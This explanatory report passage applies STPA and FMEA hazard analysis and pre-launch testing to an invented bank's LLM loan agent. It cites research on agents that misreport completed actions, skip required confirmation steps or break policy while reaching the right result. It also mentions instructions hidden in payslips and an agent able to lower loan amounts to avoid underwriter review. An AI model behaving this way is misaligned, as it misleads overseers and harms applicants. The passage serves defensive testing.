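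### Four ways an approval can be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong length of time. The team tests every command in the control structure against these four types. For the agent's "approve", the questions are:

- Could withholding an approval lead to a hazard? Yes, if the agent leaves a qualifying application open and the applicant waits past the 30th day.
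- Could giving one? Yes, if the applicant cannot afford the loan or is an impostor.
- Could giving one too early, too late or out of order? Yes, if the applicant has withdrawn in the meantime.
- Could stopping too soon or continuing too long? No, because an approval is a single call with no duration. But the rule behind it stays in force until somebody changes it, so the team should ask this about the head of personal lending.

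Each entry needs a context, because approving loans is the agent's job and is hazardous only in some conditions. The context has to describe what is actually true, such as "when the applicant's debts exceed 40% of her income". Writing "when the agent wrongly believes that her debts are low" would include one possible cause of the approval and leave out the others.

Analysts using STPA assume the worst case, so they keep an entry on the list even when an existing control addresses it. For example, approving an impostor's loan stays on the list even though the lending system rejects approvals without an identity match. The provisional match in the FMEA shows why this is sensible.

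The table below gives eight unsafe control actions, each with one way it could happen and the constraint it implies. All details are invented.

| Type | Unsafe control action | One way it could happen | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent does not approve a small loan that meets every rule [H4] | The lending system blocks a call over a formatting error, and the agent ends its run without referring the case | The agent must approve, decline or refer every completed application within two days |
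| Given | The agent approves when the applicant's debts exceed 40% of her income [H2] | The credit report is three weeks old and omits a new loan | The agent must approve only on current figures |
| Given | The agent approves when the applicant is not the person named [H1] | The identity check confirms that the details belong to a real person, and the impostor has stolen all of them | The agent must not approve until the applicant has shown that the identity is hers |
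| Too late | The agent approves after the applicant has withdrawn [H1] | She withdrew by telephone, and the call centre uses a different system | The agent must not approve a withdrawn application |
| Given | The underwriter approves a referral without reading the documents, while the problem behind it is unresolved [H1, H2] | She has 30 cases that day, the agent's summary is favourable, and the form omits the reason | The underwriter must not approve until she has seen the reason and recorded how she resolved it |
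| Withheld | The underwriter does not decide a completed application within 30 days [H4] | The queue puts the largest loans first, so small ones stay at the bottom | The underwriter must decide every referral before its deadline |
| Too long | The head of personal lending keeps the 40% limit after defaults exceed the level the board accepts [H5] | Only the collections department sees missed payments, and no default appears for months | The head of personal lending must review the limit when early missed payments pass a set level |
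| Withheld | The head of personal lending does not suspend the agent while it is approving loans wrongly [H1, H2] | She thinks only the board can do so, and it meets quarterly | A named person on duty must suspend approvals within an hour of a confirmed fault |

Half of these concern people, although the project is about an agent. The team should not put the underwriter's row down to carelessness. She might read the documents despite the flattering summary if her queue were short, and she might look at the right document even on a busy day if the reason were on the form. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list such factors one by one, because the team then overlooks how they interact and is in effect doing an FMEA.

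Some constraints need new feedback before anyone can meet them. The head of personal lending cannot review the 40% limit in time if she has to wait for defaults, but a weekly list of missed first payments would reach her by the second week of February. Missed first payments are a weaker signal than defaults because some people only set up the transfer incorrectly, so she would need to know the usual rate before reacting to a rise.

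A controller can also give the right command without getting the right result. Suppose the agent refers a case correctly, but the queue software discards any referral without a telephone number. The agent's log shows a successful referral, but the underwriter never sees the case and the applicant gets no answer. The team should therefore trace each important command through to its effect on the customer.

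### How a correct rule gives a wrong decision

A process model is a controller's representation of the situation it is controlling. A person's process model is her mental picture of the case, while the loan agent's consists mostly of the application text, the tool results and whatever the agent has already written about them. The agent applies its rules to this representation, so an error in it can lead to a wrong decision even when the rule is correct.

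At Moerdijk, the designers and operators all believed that the reactor's catalyst could not react with the liquid they used to warm it. According to Leveson, tests had once supported this belief, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests.

A credit report can go out of date in the same way. Suppose the bank saves money by reusing any report less than 30 days old. An applicant earns $5,000 a month, and her report lists debts costing $1,600 a month, so the calculator returns a ratio of 32% and the agent approves. But she took out a car loan at $450 a month ten days earlier, after the bureau produced the report. Her real ratio is 41%, so the agent should have declined. The report was accurate when the bureau issued it, the calculator divided correctly, and the agent followed rule 4.

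The bank could pull a new report immediately before each approval. This would remove the delay that the bank causes, but the report would still omit any debt that the other lender has not yet reported. The team should record the remaining delay as a residual risk, or ask applicants about recent borrowing.

An applicant can also deliberately mislead the agent. To cover security, the handbook adds the question of how an adversary could produce the same false feedback. Suppose the income tool looks up the payroll record by the employee number on the uploaded payslip. An applicant earns $3,000 a month and has monthly debts of $1,500, a ratio of 50%. She replaces her employee number with that of a colleague who has the same surname and earns $4,500, and changes her stated income to match. The tool finds the colleague's genuine record and reports a match. The ratio now appears to be 33%, so the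 agent approves the application.

The document is false, but the payroll record is real and the income check worked as designed. Telling the agent to look harder for forged payslips might help occasionally. A more reliable fix would be to have the tool look up the record using details the identity check has already confirmed, because the applicant cannot edit those details.

Correct feedback can also mislead the controller. If the credit bureau's service is down, the tool might return an empty list of debts. An agent that reads this as "no debts" calculates a ratio of 0% and approves. The tool needs to return different results for "the bureau has no debts on file" and "the bureau did not respond".

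### Setting bounds on what the agent can do

An analyst can list every command an automatic braking system can give, because there are only a few. A language model can write anything, so the analyst keeps the list finite by counting only what the agent's tools allow it to do. Text that no tool acts on and nobody reads has no effect outside the agent, so the analyst can leave it out.

For each tool, the analyst needs to know the values the agent can supply, the systems the tool can reach and the permissions of the account it runs under, as well as its name. Free-text fields need particular care. The refer tool includes a summary written by the agent, and a favourable summary can influence the underwriter almost as much as a command. The bank could reduce this influence by having the lending system fill in the figures and the reason for the referral.

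An agent can also leak private information from one tool through another, even when each tool works correctly and there is no attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Doshi and colleagues consider agents with a narrow task easier to secure, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

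They sort what an agent may do into four groups, which software outside the agent enforces. For the loan agent, they might look like this:

- Forbidden: approving a loan without a verified identity.
- Required: sending a notice after every refusal.
- Allowed without asking: reading the application.
- Allowed only if a person confirms: lending more than $10,000.

The last group should stay small, because people who receive too many confirmation requests start approving them out of habit. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent, and a program found no privacy violation in any sequence up to a fixed length. They had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

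If the analyst sets the bound too narrowly, the analysis omits everything outside it. Suppose she records the "read application" tool as read-only, but an engineer has connected it through an old database account that can also edit applications. The agent could change a requested amount from $12,000 to $10,000, and the loan would no longer need an underwriter. Because "edit application" is not in the control structure, nobody checks it against the four types, looks for causes, writes a constraint or plans a test. The finished table still looks complete. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types provably cover every unsafe control action, but this holds only for commands the analyst listed.

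If the analyst sets the bound too wide and includes everything a language model could conceivably do with a computer, the team will spend its time on actions the agent has no means of taking.

The bank should therefore take the list from the agent's real permissions, not from its design documents. A security engineer can log in with the agent's accounts and try to edit an application, open an outside website or read another customer's file. If any attempt succeeds, the bank can remove the permission or add the action to the control structure. It needs to repeat these tests whenever someone adds a tool or changes an account.

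### Published uses in finance

Published examples of STPA in finance are scarce. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Hazard Analysis Tool Adapted to Analyze Coast Guard Finances* (2014) describes how a Coast Guard officer used STPA to study the service's new financial management system for his MIT thesis. Starting from one generic purchase, he found 205 causal factors, including excessive workload and lack of training, for hazards such as committing more money than was available. In *Towards Improved Certification of Complex FinTech Systems*, Sharifi, Amyot and colleagues applied STPA to a company that holds digital assets for others and turned the results into assurance cases for regulators, auditors and insurers.

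Other work applies Leveson's theory to financial events that have already happened. *Engineering financial safety*, an MIT thesis she supervised, uses a related method of accident analysis to examine part of the 2007–2008 crisis. Vecellio (2014), in *High Frequency Trading, Accident Investigation, and the 6 May 2010 Stock Market Flash Crash*, models a futures market in which trading stopped for five seconds whenever the next trade would fall outside a set price range. The exchange's policy fixed the length of the halt, and no feedback on whether the market had calmed could extend it, so the halt command could end too soon. The paper is short and does not show that a longer halt would have prevented the crash. But a bank could make the same mistake by suspending its agent after an incident and restarting it automatically the next morning.

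None of these examples covers consumer lending or an agent built on a language model. The closest work on agents concerns AI companies' own use of them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines how an agent that runs research experiments might leak a company's code. Aviation organizations, by contrast, can use official guidance on STPA from ICAO (2024), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. A bank that adopts the method will probably have to train its own staff and persuade a validator who has never seen it.

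### Choosing between STPA and FMEA

The number of entries in an STPA grows quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Suppose the invented bank's team counts 15 commands, eight from the agent and seven from people. Testing them against the four types of unsafe control action takes 60 questions, as many as the FMEA's ten steps and six guide words. If every question revealed an unsafe control action with four scenarios, the team would have 240 scenarios, which would take 40 hours of meetings at ten minutes per scenario. Many will not apply, and the team can cut the work further by starting with the commands that move money or refuse credit.

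STPA also takes longer to learn. Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Introduction* that an introduction of less than five and a half hours leads only to superficial analysis, and contrasts this with about 40 hours of hands-on training. Even trained analysts can reach different results. Carlucci and colleagues say that two analysts with the same sources could plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. The bank could have two people draw the control structure separately, then discuss every difference before the team continues.

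For the loan agent, the two methods produce different lists of problems. Using FMEA, the team finds the duplicate payment after a time-out, the December payslip and the provisional identity match, because the method examines each tool closely. Using STPA, it finds the missing reason on the referral form, the defaults that nobody sees and the absence of anyone who can suspend the agent. The team could find the old credit report with either method. FMEA produces priorities and named owners, while STPA produces constraints that engineers can build and testers can check. The bank cannot learn from either method how often any of these problems will occur.

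Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more, at lower cost. They have spent years developing and teaching it, and Leveson herself says that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist. The bank is safer choosing by the kind of agent it has:

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| The agent drafts letters that an employee checks and sends | A short FMEA |
| The agent sorts incoming documents in a fixed sequence, and staff notice errors the same day | FMEA |
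| The bank has not yet decided what the agent may do | STPA, because it needs only a rough control structure |
| Several people or agents share a decision, or its results take months to appear | STPA, then FMEA on the most important tools |

The loan agent belongs in the last row. The team should do the STPA first, because the constraints it produces show which tools to study closely. "The agent must approve only on current figures" depends on the credit report and income tools, and the ban on lending to impostors depends on the identity tool. An FMEA of those three tools might take a day. If it shows that the identity tool can file a provisional match, the team should go back to the control structure and check who else relies on that result, probably the underwriters.

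A bank with only a few days for the whole exercise could limit the STPA to the commands "approve", "decline" and "refer". It should still include the people above and below the agent, because leaving them out would save little time and the analysis would miss most of the problems that FMEA cannot find.

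## Testing the listed failures before launch

Once the invented bank has its list of failures, tests can show how often the agent produces some of them and whether the controls work. Tests can also reveal failures that nobody listed.

### Turning a failure into a test

*ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, defines a test as a task description, a starting state, a set of tools and a check that compares the final state with the starting one. A bank should also test the steps the agent takes, because the final state looks the same whether or not the agent verified the customer's identity before pulling the credit report.

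Each test therefore needs a starting state, an input, the actions the agent must or must not take, and a pass rule that two people would apply the same way. The table below gives these four things for two failures on the bank's list, with invented details.

| | Missing credit report | Wrong reason for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Listed failure | The credit bureau is down, and the agent reads the empty reply as "no debts" | The agent refuses correctly, but its notice gives a reason that no rule considers |
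| Starting state | The identity and income tools work; the simulated bureau does not respond | All tools work; the credit report shows debts of $1,800 a month and two late payments |
| Input | A request for $8,000, with a verified income of $5,000 a month | A request for $9,000, with a verified income of $4,000 a month, so the ratio is 45% |
| Required action | Refer the case and give the missing report as the reason | Decline once and state that debts are too high in relation to income |
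| Forbidden action | Any attempt to approve or decline | Any other reason in the notice, such as the late payments |
| Pass rule | The log shows one referral with the right reason and no attempt to approve or decline, even one that the lending system rejected | The lending system holds one refusal, and its notice gives the required reason and no other |

Writing the missing-report test exposes a gap in the repaired rules. Without a credit report, the agent has no ratio to check. If it took the "otherwise, decline" in rule 4 literally, it would refuse the applicant and give her debts as the reason, when the actual cause was the bureau's outage. Before anyone can write the pass rule, the head of personal lending has to decide what the agent should do in this case. The table assumes she chooses referral.

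The rule also counts attempts that the lending system rejected. Otherwise, a working control would hide a faulty agent from the bank until the control broke. Engineers should test the control separately by sending a forbidden approval straight to the lending system.

An agent that referred every application would pass the missing-report test, so the team should pair that test with one in which the bureau responds, the ratio is 35% and the agent must approve.

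### The stages of testing

Engineers start with component tests, which check each tool without the language model. They can give the calculator a ratio of 40.4%, look up a person with two employers in the income tool, and try to approve a loan in the lending system with no identity match on file. Ordinary code usually gives the same answer for the same input, so one run per case is enough until someone changes the code.

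Next, the team runs the whole agent in a copy of the bank's systems, with simulated customers and tools. The loan agent does not talk to applicants, so the team simulates them with invented application files. For an agent that chats, a second language model usually plays the customer. The team can make simulated tools time out or return a provisional identity match on demand, but might wait months for the real tools to do so.

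Testers then attack the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a payslip or submitting a colleague's employee number. When a trick fails, they adapt it, which a fixed set of tests cannot do. Testers cannot estimate the agent's failure rate in live use from the share of attacks it resists, because a fraudster who finds one trick that works will keep using it.

Replaying past cases adds real documents, including faint scans and payslips in unfamiliar layouts. The simulated tools return whatever the real ones returned at the time. To work out the expected answers, the team should apply the repaired rules to the recorded figures and ask an underwriter about unclear cases. It should not use the old decisions as the expected answers, because the underwriters did not always follow the written rules.

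In shadow mode, the agent works on live applications, but its decisions have no effect. This adds the current mix of applicants and the real tools, with their delays and outages, to the test. The agent should reuse the credit report the bank has already pulled, because a new request would leave a second enquiry on the applicant's file. Underwriters should not see the agent's decisions, which could influence their own and spoil the comparison. Shadow mode cannot reveal failures that happen only when the agent's decisions take effect, such as a duplicate payment or a flood of referrals.

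Those failures can appear in a limited release, where the agent decides a small share of real cases. With invented limits, the bank might give it 5% of applications, all for $3,000 or less, which caps its lending at $300,000 a month. An employee could confirm each approval before the money goes out. The bank should decide beforehand what would make it stop the release, such as a single loan to an impostor. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) recommends shadow mode, a small first release and human review before the full launch of any high-impact agent.

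### Why the final answer is not enough

Payzun and colleagues argue that a benchmark score, or any check of final answers alone, cannot show that a financial system is ready. The answer can look right even if the agent used the wrong source, ignored its permissions or skipped a referral. They distinguish black-box tests, which look only at the input and the final output, from white-box tests, which examine the full trace of tool calls, parameters, retries and handovers. Grey-box tests use partial information, such as a summary of the tool calls. The more power an agent has over real systems, the more of the trace they want testers to examine.

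Testing components separately also helps explain a wrong answer. Suppose the agent approves an applicant whose real ratio is 50%. The team can rerun the case with a simulated income tool that returns the correct figure. If the agent now declines, the income tool was probably at fault. If it approves again, the team should look at the model and its instructions. Payzun and colleagues work at Prometeia, which has experience validating such systems for financial institutions, but their argument includes no measurements.

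Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents reach the right result in the wrong way. They used τ-bench, a test in which a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop and a program checks the final state of the database. Three models attempted each task four times. GPT-5 then read the transcripts and checked six things:

- whether the agent's actions followed the company's policy
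- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it reported data accurately
- whether it had done what it said it had done
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right result but fails any of these checks.

| Model and setting | Right result | Right result, no violation | Corrupt share of successes | Right result in all four runs | Right result in all four, no violation |
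|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

A company choosing a model for its shop by final results alone would prefer Mistral to Kimi, although Kimi completed more tasks without a violation. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violation was taking actions that broke policy. After a customer agreed to an action, it also repeatedly promised to carry it out and then never called the tool. The bank's FMEA team had already listed this failure for the loan agent.

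The corrupt share counts misstatements to the customer as well as forbidden actions such as unauthorised refunds, and gives them equal weight, so a bank should count the violations it cares about separately. GPT-5 also graded its own runs. The researchers read all 131 airline cases it had marked as corrupt and agreed with about 94% to 95% of them, but this check does not show how many violations it missed. The models date from 2025, so a bank should expect different figures from current models.

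*Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026) examines a single skipped step in a payment system made up of several agents. The study ran 1,000 requests five times on each of 18 language models, for 90,000 runs in total. A payment should involve ten handovers between agents, including a return to the customer for confirmation before the system charges her. When customers wrote something direct, such as "Process my payment", ten models sometimes skipped the confirmation. Four of those ten had perfect scores for completing payments and for a measure of handovers that ignored their order.

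Huang and colleagues found the shortcut by comparing the expected sequence of handovers with the actual one. A run that skips the confirmation makes eight of the ten expected handovers and no unexpected ones, so its recall is 80%, its precision is 100%, and its combined score is 88.9%. GPT-4.1 averaged 99.96% on payments. Since each shortcut lowers a run's score by 11.1 points, GPT-4.1 must have skipped the confirmation in roughly 0.4% of payment runs, or four or five out of 1,250. At that rate, the loan agent would skip a required step in about seven applications a month. The bank should therefore report the number of runs with a skipped step, because an average of 99.96% makes them easy to overlook.

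Better prompts and fixed routing rules raised one weak model's payment completion rate by more than 90 percentage points. Enforcing the confirmation in software would be a hard limit, but Huang and colleagues left that to future work.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes a certain error in a share *p* of applications. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

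(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate computer networks, uses this "rule of three" to set the number of runs.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this still allows in 2,000 applications a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
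| 2,000 | 0.15% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2, or one every five months |

After 300 clean runs, the agent could still be making the error about 20 times a month. The bank would need about 30,000 clean runs, or 15 months of its applications, to show that the agent lends to an impostor in fewer than one in 10,000 applications. A month in shadow mode provides only 2,000 runs. The bank should therefore rely mainly on hard limits to guard against its worst losses, because engineers can check those limits by examining and testing the code.

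Requiring agents to pass every trial also lets many faulty ones through. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which tests robots, calculates that a skill with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials without a failure. At a true rate of 2%, the chance is still 13%.

A team can continue the test after one failure, but it then needs more runs to support the same claim. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one failure or 105 with two.

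The team will often change the agent after a failure and start testing again. Earlier clean runs then no longer count, because they came from a different version. Repeated attempts can also produce a clean record by luck. If the true failure rate is 1% and none of the changes help, each batch of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of being clean, and ten batches have about a 40% chance of including at least one clean batch. The bank should keep the results of every batch and show them all to the validator.

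The simple bound also assumes that the team chose the number of runs in advance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a bound that stays valid even if a team checks it after every run and stops when it looks good enough. The bound is an upper limit on the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure not yet seen. In its basic form, it requires test cases drawn independently from the same mix of cases that the agent will meet in live use.

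Creating a rare condition on purpose can reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose, for illustration, that bureau outages affect 1% of applications. If the agent handles 300 simulated outages correctly, it probably fails in fewer than 1% of outages, or fewer than one in 10,000 applications. This bound covers only failures caused by outages, and it assumes that simulated outages are at least as hard for the agent as real ones. That may be wrong if a real outage returns half a report instead of nothing, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study of tests for dangerous capabilities, makes a similar assumption about runs that start from prepared states, and stresses that the test itself does not check it.

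### Near-duplicate cases

The easiest way to get 300 tests is to take ten old applications and make 30 versions of each with new names and amounts. If the agent's mistakes depend on the layout of the payslip, all 30 versions of an application will pass or fail together, and the team has only ten independent results. Ten clean results give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, compared with 1% for 300 independent clean results. The real bound lies between the two, depending on how much the versions share the features that affect the agent's mistakes.

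Running the same case again has a similar problem. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, 11 of 13 agents had no task in one category that they solved on all three attempts, and the failures in that category recurred from one attempt to the next. The team should therefore count the different applicants, employers and document types, and report those counts alongside the number of runs. Near-duplicates are still useful for finding what triggers a failure. If the agent misreads only payslips with a bonus line, testing 30 versions of one payslip may reveal this quickly.

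### Repeating the same case

The loan agent can also approve an application in one run and refuse it in the next. If it handles a case correctly 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of eight correct runs in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Researchers write the chance that all *k* runs succeed as pass^*k*. Another measure, pass@*k*, requires only one success in *k* runs, so it makes an agent look much more reliable. On their shop tasks, Cao and colleagues measured a pass@4 of 92% and a pass^4 of 58% for GPT-5, before checking for violations.

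The same results show that the independence assumption can be wrong. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of single runs. If the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have succeeded four times in a row on 39% of tasks. It did so on 58%, probably because some tasks were consistently easy for it and others consistently hard.

Two agents that are each right 90% of the time can need different fixes. One might always fail on the same tenth of cases, perhaps those with self-employed applicants, and the bank could send these to an underwriter. The other might fail on any case one time in ten, so the bank cannot tell in advance which cases to refer, and two applicants with the same figures may get different answers. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates these patterns by sorting tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never.

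*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time, because varying steps make compliance audits harder even when the result is the same. The bank could run each important case eight times and require eight passes for the most severe failures. But eight clean runs still give an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate for that one case, so this test is better at detecting instability than proving that an agent is stable.

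### Simulated customers

Simulated customers can make the test too easy for an agent that talks to customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers tended to be polite and to provide all their details at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of those from people. The participants were paid to play a role, and real borrowers worried about money may be even harder to deal with.

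The choice of simulator also changes the score. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of shop tasks with one simulated customer and 75.9% with another. The researchers then tested the agent with people on 18 of the tasks, and it succeeded in 50.6% of attempts with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator also predicted results less accurately for the second group. A lender that tested only with simulated customers could miss such a difference, which might lead to unlawful discrimination.

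Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full set of tests with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Applications written by a language model may be too tidy, so the bank should compare a sample of them with real applications before relying on the generated ones.

### Language models as graders

Code can check most of the loan agent's pass rules, such as whether the log contains an attempt to approve. Free text, like the reasons in a refusal notice, needs a reader, and banks may use a second language model because people are slow and expensive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the grader's mistakes affect the score:

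measured pass rate = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Here θ is the true pass rate, *q*₁ is the share of good runs that the grader passes, and *q*₀ is the share of bad runs that it fails. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 notices are correct, and the grader passes 98% of the correct notices and fails 70% of the wrong ones. It therefore passes 882 correct notices and 30 of the 100 wrong ones. The measured pass rate is 91.2%, which is close to the true 90% even though the grader missed many of the wrong notices.

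Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

θ = (measured pass rate + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The grader's misses also make a clean record weaker evidence. If the grader catches only 70% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean runs rises from 1% to 1.4%, or from 20 applications a month to 28.

To estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁, people have to label a sample that the grader has also judged. A good agent produces few wrong notices, so the team may have to write some and mix them in. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled cases narrowed the uncertainty in the pass rate to ten percentage points. That could be useful for a common failure but is far too wide for one that must stay below one in 1,000. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can go wrong if the labelled cases differ from the tested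 ones, or if a team applies one set of labels to several models. The bank should therefore label a new sample when it changes the agent's model.

Detailed marking instructions help a language model grade more like a human expert. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's grades for financial spreadsheets with those of experts, and the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.62 when the model had a detailed rubric. The model still rated the work too highly, and it favoured its own work so clearly that the researchers left its results out of part of their analysis. For refusal notices, "Does the notice give any reason other than the debt-to-income ratio?" is a better question for the grader than "Is this notice accurate?"

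Adding more graders may not help much, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised grading model made 84 errors with high confidence. In 73 of those cases, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. A person should therefore read some of the notices that every grader passed, as well as those on which they disagreed.

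## How complete a failure list is

The invented bank can plan tests only for failures that somebody has listed, so it needs some idea of how many are missing from the list. Nobody has a full list to compare it with, so researchers have compared one team's list with another's, or with incidents that staff reported. Most of this research comes from hospitals and the car industry, so only part of it applies to bank agents.

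### Two hospital teams, one process

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, asked two teams at a London hospital trust to use FMEA to analyse the same process, the use of intravenous vancomycin and gentamicin. These antibiotics can damage the kidneys if the dose is wrong. Each team had seven members, including a senior doctor, a nurse and at least two pharmacists, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both teams followed the same ground rules and settled every score by consensus. The people running the meetings stayed out of the discussion.

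| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steps in the process | 8 | 10 | Largely the same |
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Highest risk priority number (RPN) | 168 | 576 | No shared failure had the same RPN |

The teams agreed on how the process worked but not on how it could fail. Only a fifth of the 83 different failures they listed appeared on both lists. Some of the difference probably came from who was on each team. Team 1 included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, while Team 2 had four pharmacists and included a pharmacy review at two points in the process.

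The teams also disagreed about which failures were urgent. Team 1 gave "wrong patient identified" an RPN of 12, while Team 2 gave it 168. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. If the hospital had acted on every failure with an RPN of 168 or more, it would have had three projects from Team 1's list and 34 from Team 2's. The RPNs for all 50 failures totaled 3,589 for Team 1 and 11,585 for Team 2. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) gives the totals as 1,165 and 4,518, but those figures cover only the 17 shared failures.

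Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that members of a single team also score failures very differently, and that how the team combines the scores can change the ranking. They suggest scoring by consensus because it reveals disagreements. This seems sensible within a team, but Shebl's two teams both scored by consensus and still disagreed with each other.

Shebl compared only one pair of teams, made up of volunteers, and could not match the teams for experience. She also struggled to decide which failures were the same, because one team often described a problem in more detail than the other. The teams also worked quickly. Seven people meeting for six hours comes to 42 staff hours, while *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012), quoted by Westgard, estimates an average of about 96 in published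 hospital studies. Short sessions tend to produce the obvious failures. In a radiotherapy training course described in *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, groups with little time for discussion mostly listed common problems from routine practice.

The loan agent's procedure is simpler than the hospital's, which might help two bank teams agree. But the hospital staff had been giving these antibiotics for years, while nobody at the bank has worked with the agent. The bank should probably expect no more agreement than Shebl found, and it should not treat one team's ranking as a fact about the agent.

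### Comparing the lists with real incidents

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) then checked the two lists against three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of the 22 reports relevant to the process, 13 described a type of failure that the teams had listed. With so few reports, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from just under 40% to nearly 80%.

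Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses. This was the most commonly reported failure, yet 14 experienced people left it out. One team mentioned a missed dose, but only as a possible effect of an unclear change on the drug chart. The group would almost certainly have found it by using the HAZOP guide word "no", since "no" combined with "give the drug" describes an omitted dose. The equivalent at the bank is an application that nobody decides.

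The teams' severity scores were also much higher than those in the reports, which recorded either no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that people imagining a failure assume its worst effect, while people reporting one have seen what happened. Overestimating severity is fairly harmless for a bank planning controls, although it can make every failure look equally urgent.

Incident reports are a poor measure of a failure list's completeness because staff report so few errors. In one comparison that Shebl and colleagues cite, a hospital's reporting system caught only about 6% of the harmful events that a review of patient records found. The 59% match therefore does not measure how complete the lists were. But nearly all of the incidents happened before the teams met, so the teams could have improved their lists by reading the reports first.

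The invented bank could do this with two years of complaints, fraud cases and underwriting errors. These records would help most with failures that can happen whether a person or an AI agent makes the decision, such as stolen identities and lost referrals. They would not include cases of a language model following instructions hidden in a payslip, because the bank has only used human underwriters.

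### FMEA and STPA on the same system

Two methods can produce similar failure lists, even if two teams using the same method produce different ones. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if she does not respond. It compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system and concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results". This conflicts with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more.

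The two methods can identify the same event from different starting points. In the FMEA, the analyst might start with a software defect in the part that calculates brake pressure and find that it could cause unwanted braking. In the STPA, the analyst starts with the command to brake and asks when giving it would be dangerous. FMEA considers one cause at a time, as Sulaman and colleagues also note, so the results should differ most where several failures have to combine.

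*Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, the earlier STPA by Sulaman et al., found 14 inadequate control commands in its first step and rated the effort as "moderate". That rating is an impression from one project and cannot be compared with the 96 hours for a hospital FMEA.

The comparison was qualitative, so it does not establish which method misses more. At least one researcher took part in both analyses, and knowing the STPA results may have made the FMEA results more similar to them. The FMEA's detection scale, as printed, gives the highest scores to causes that the controls are most likely to catch, which is the reverse of normal practice. This would distort the priorities but not the list of failures.

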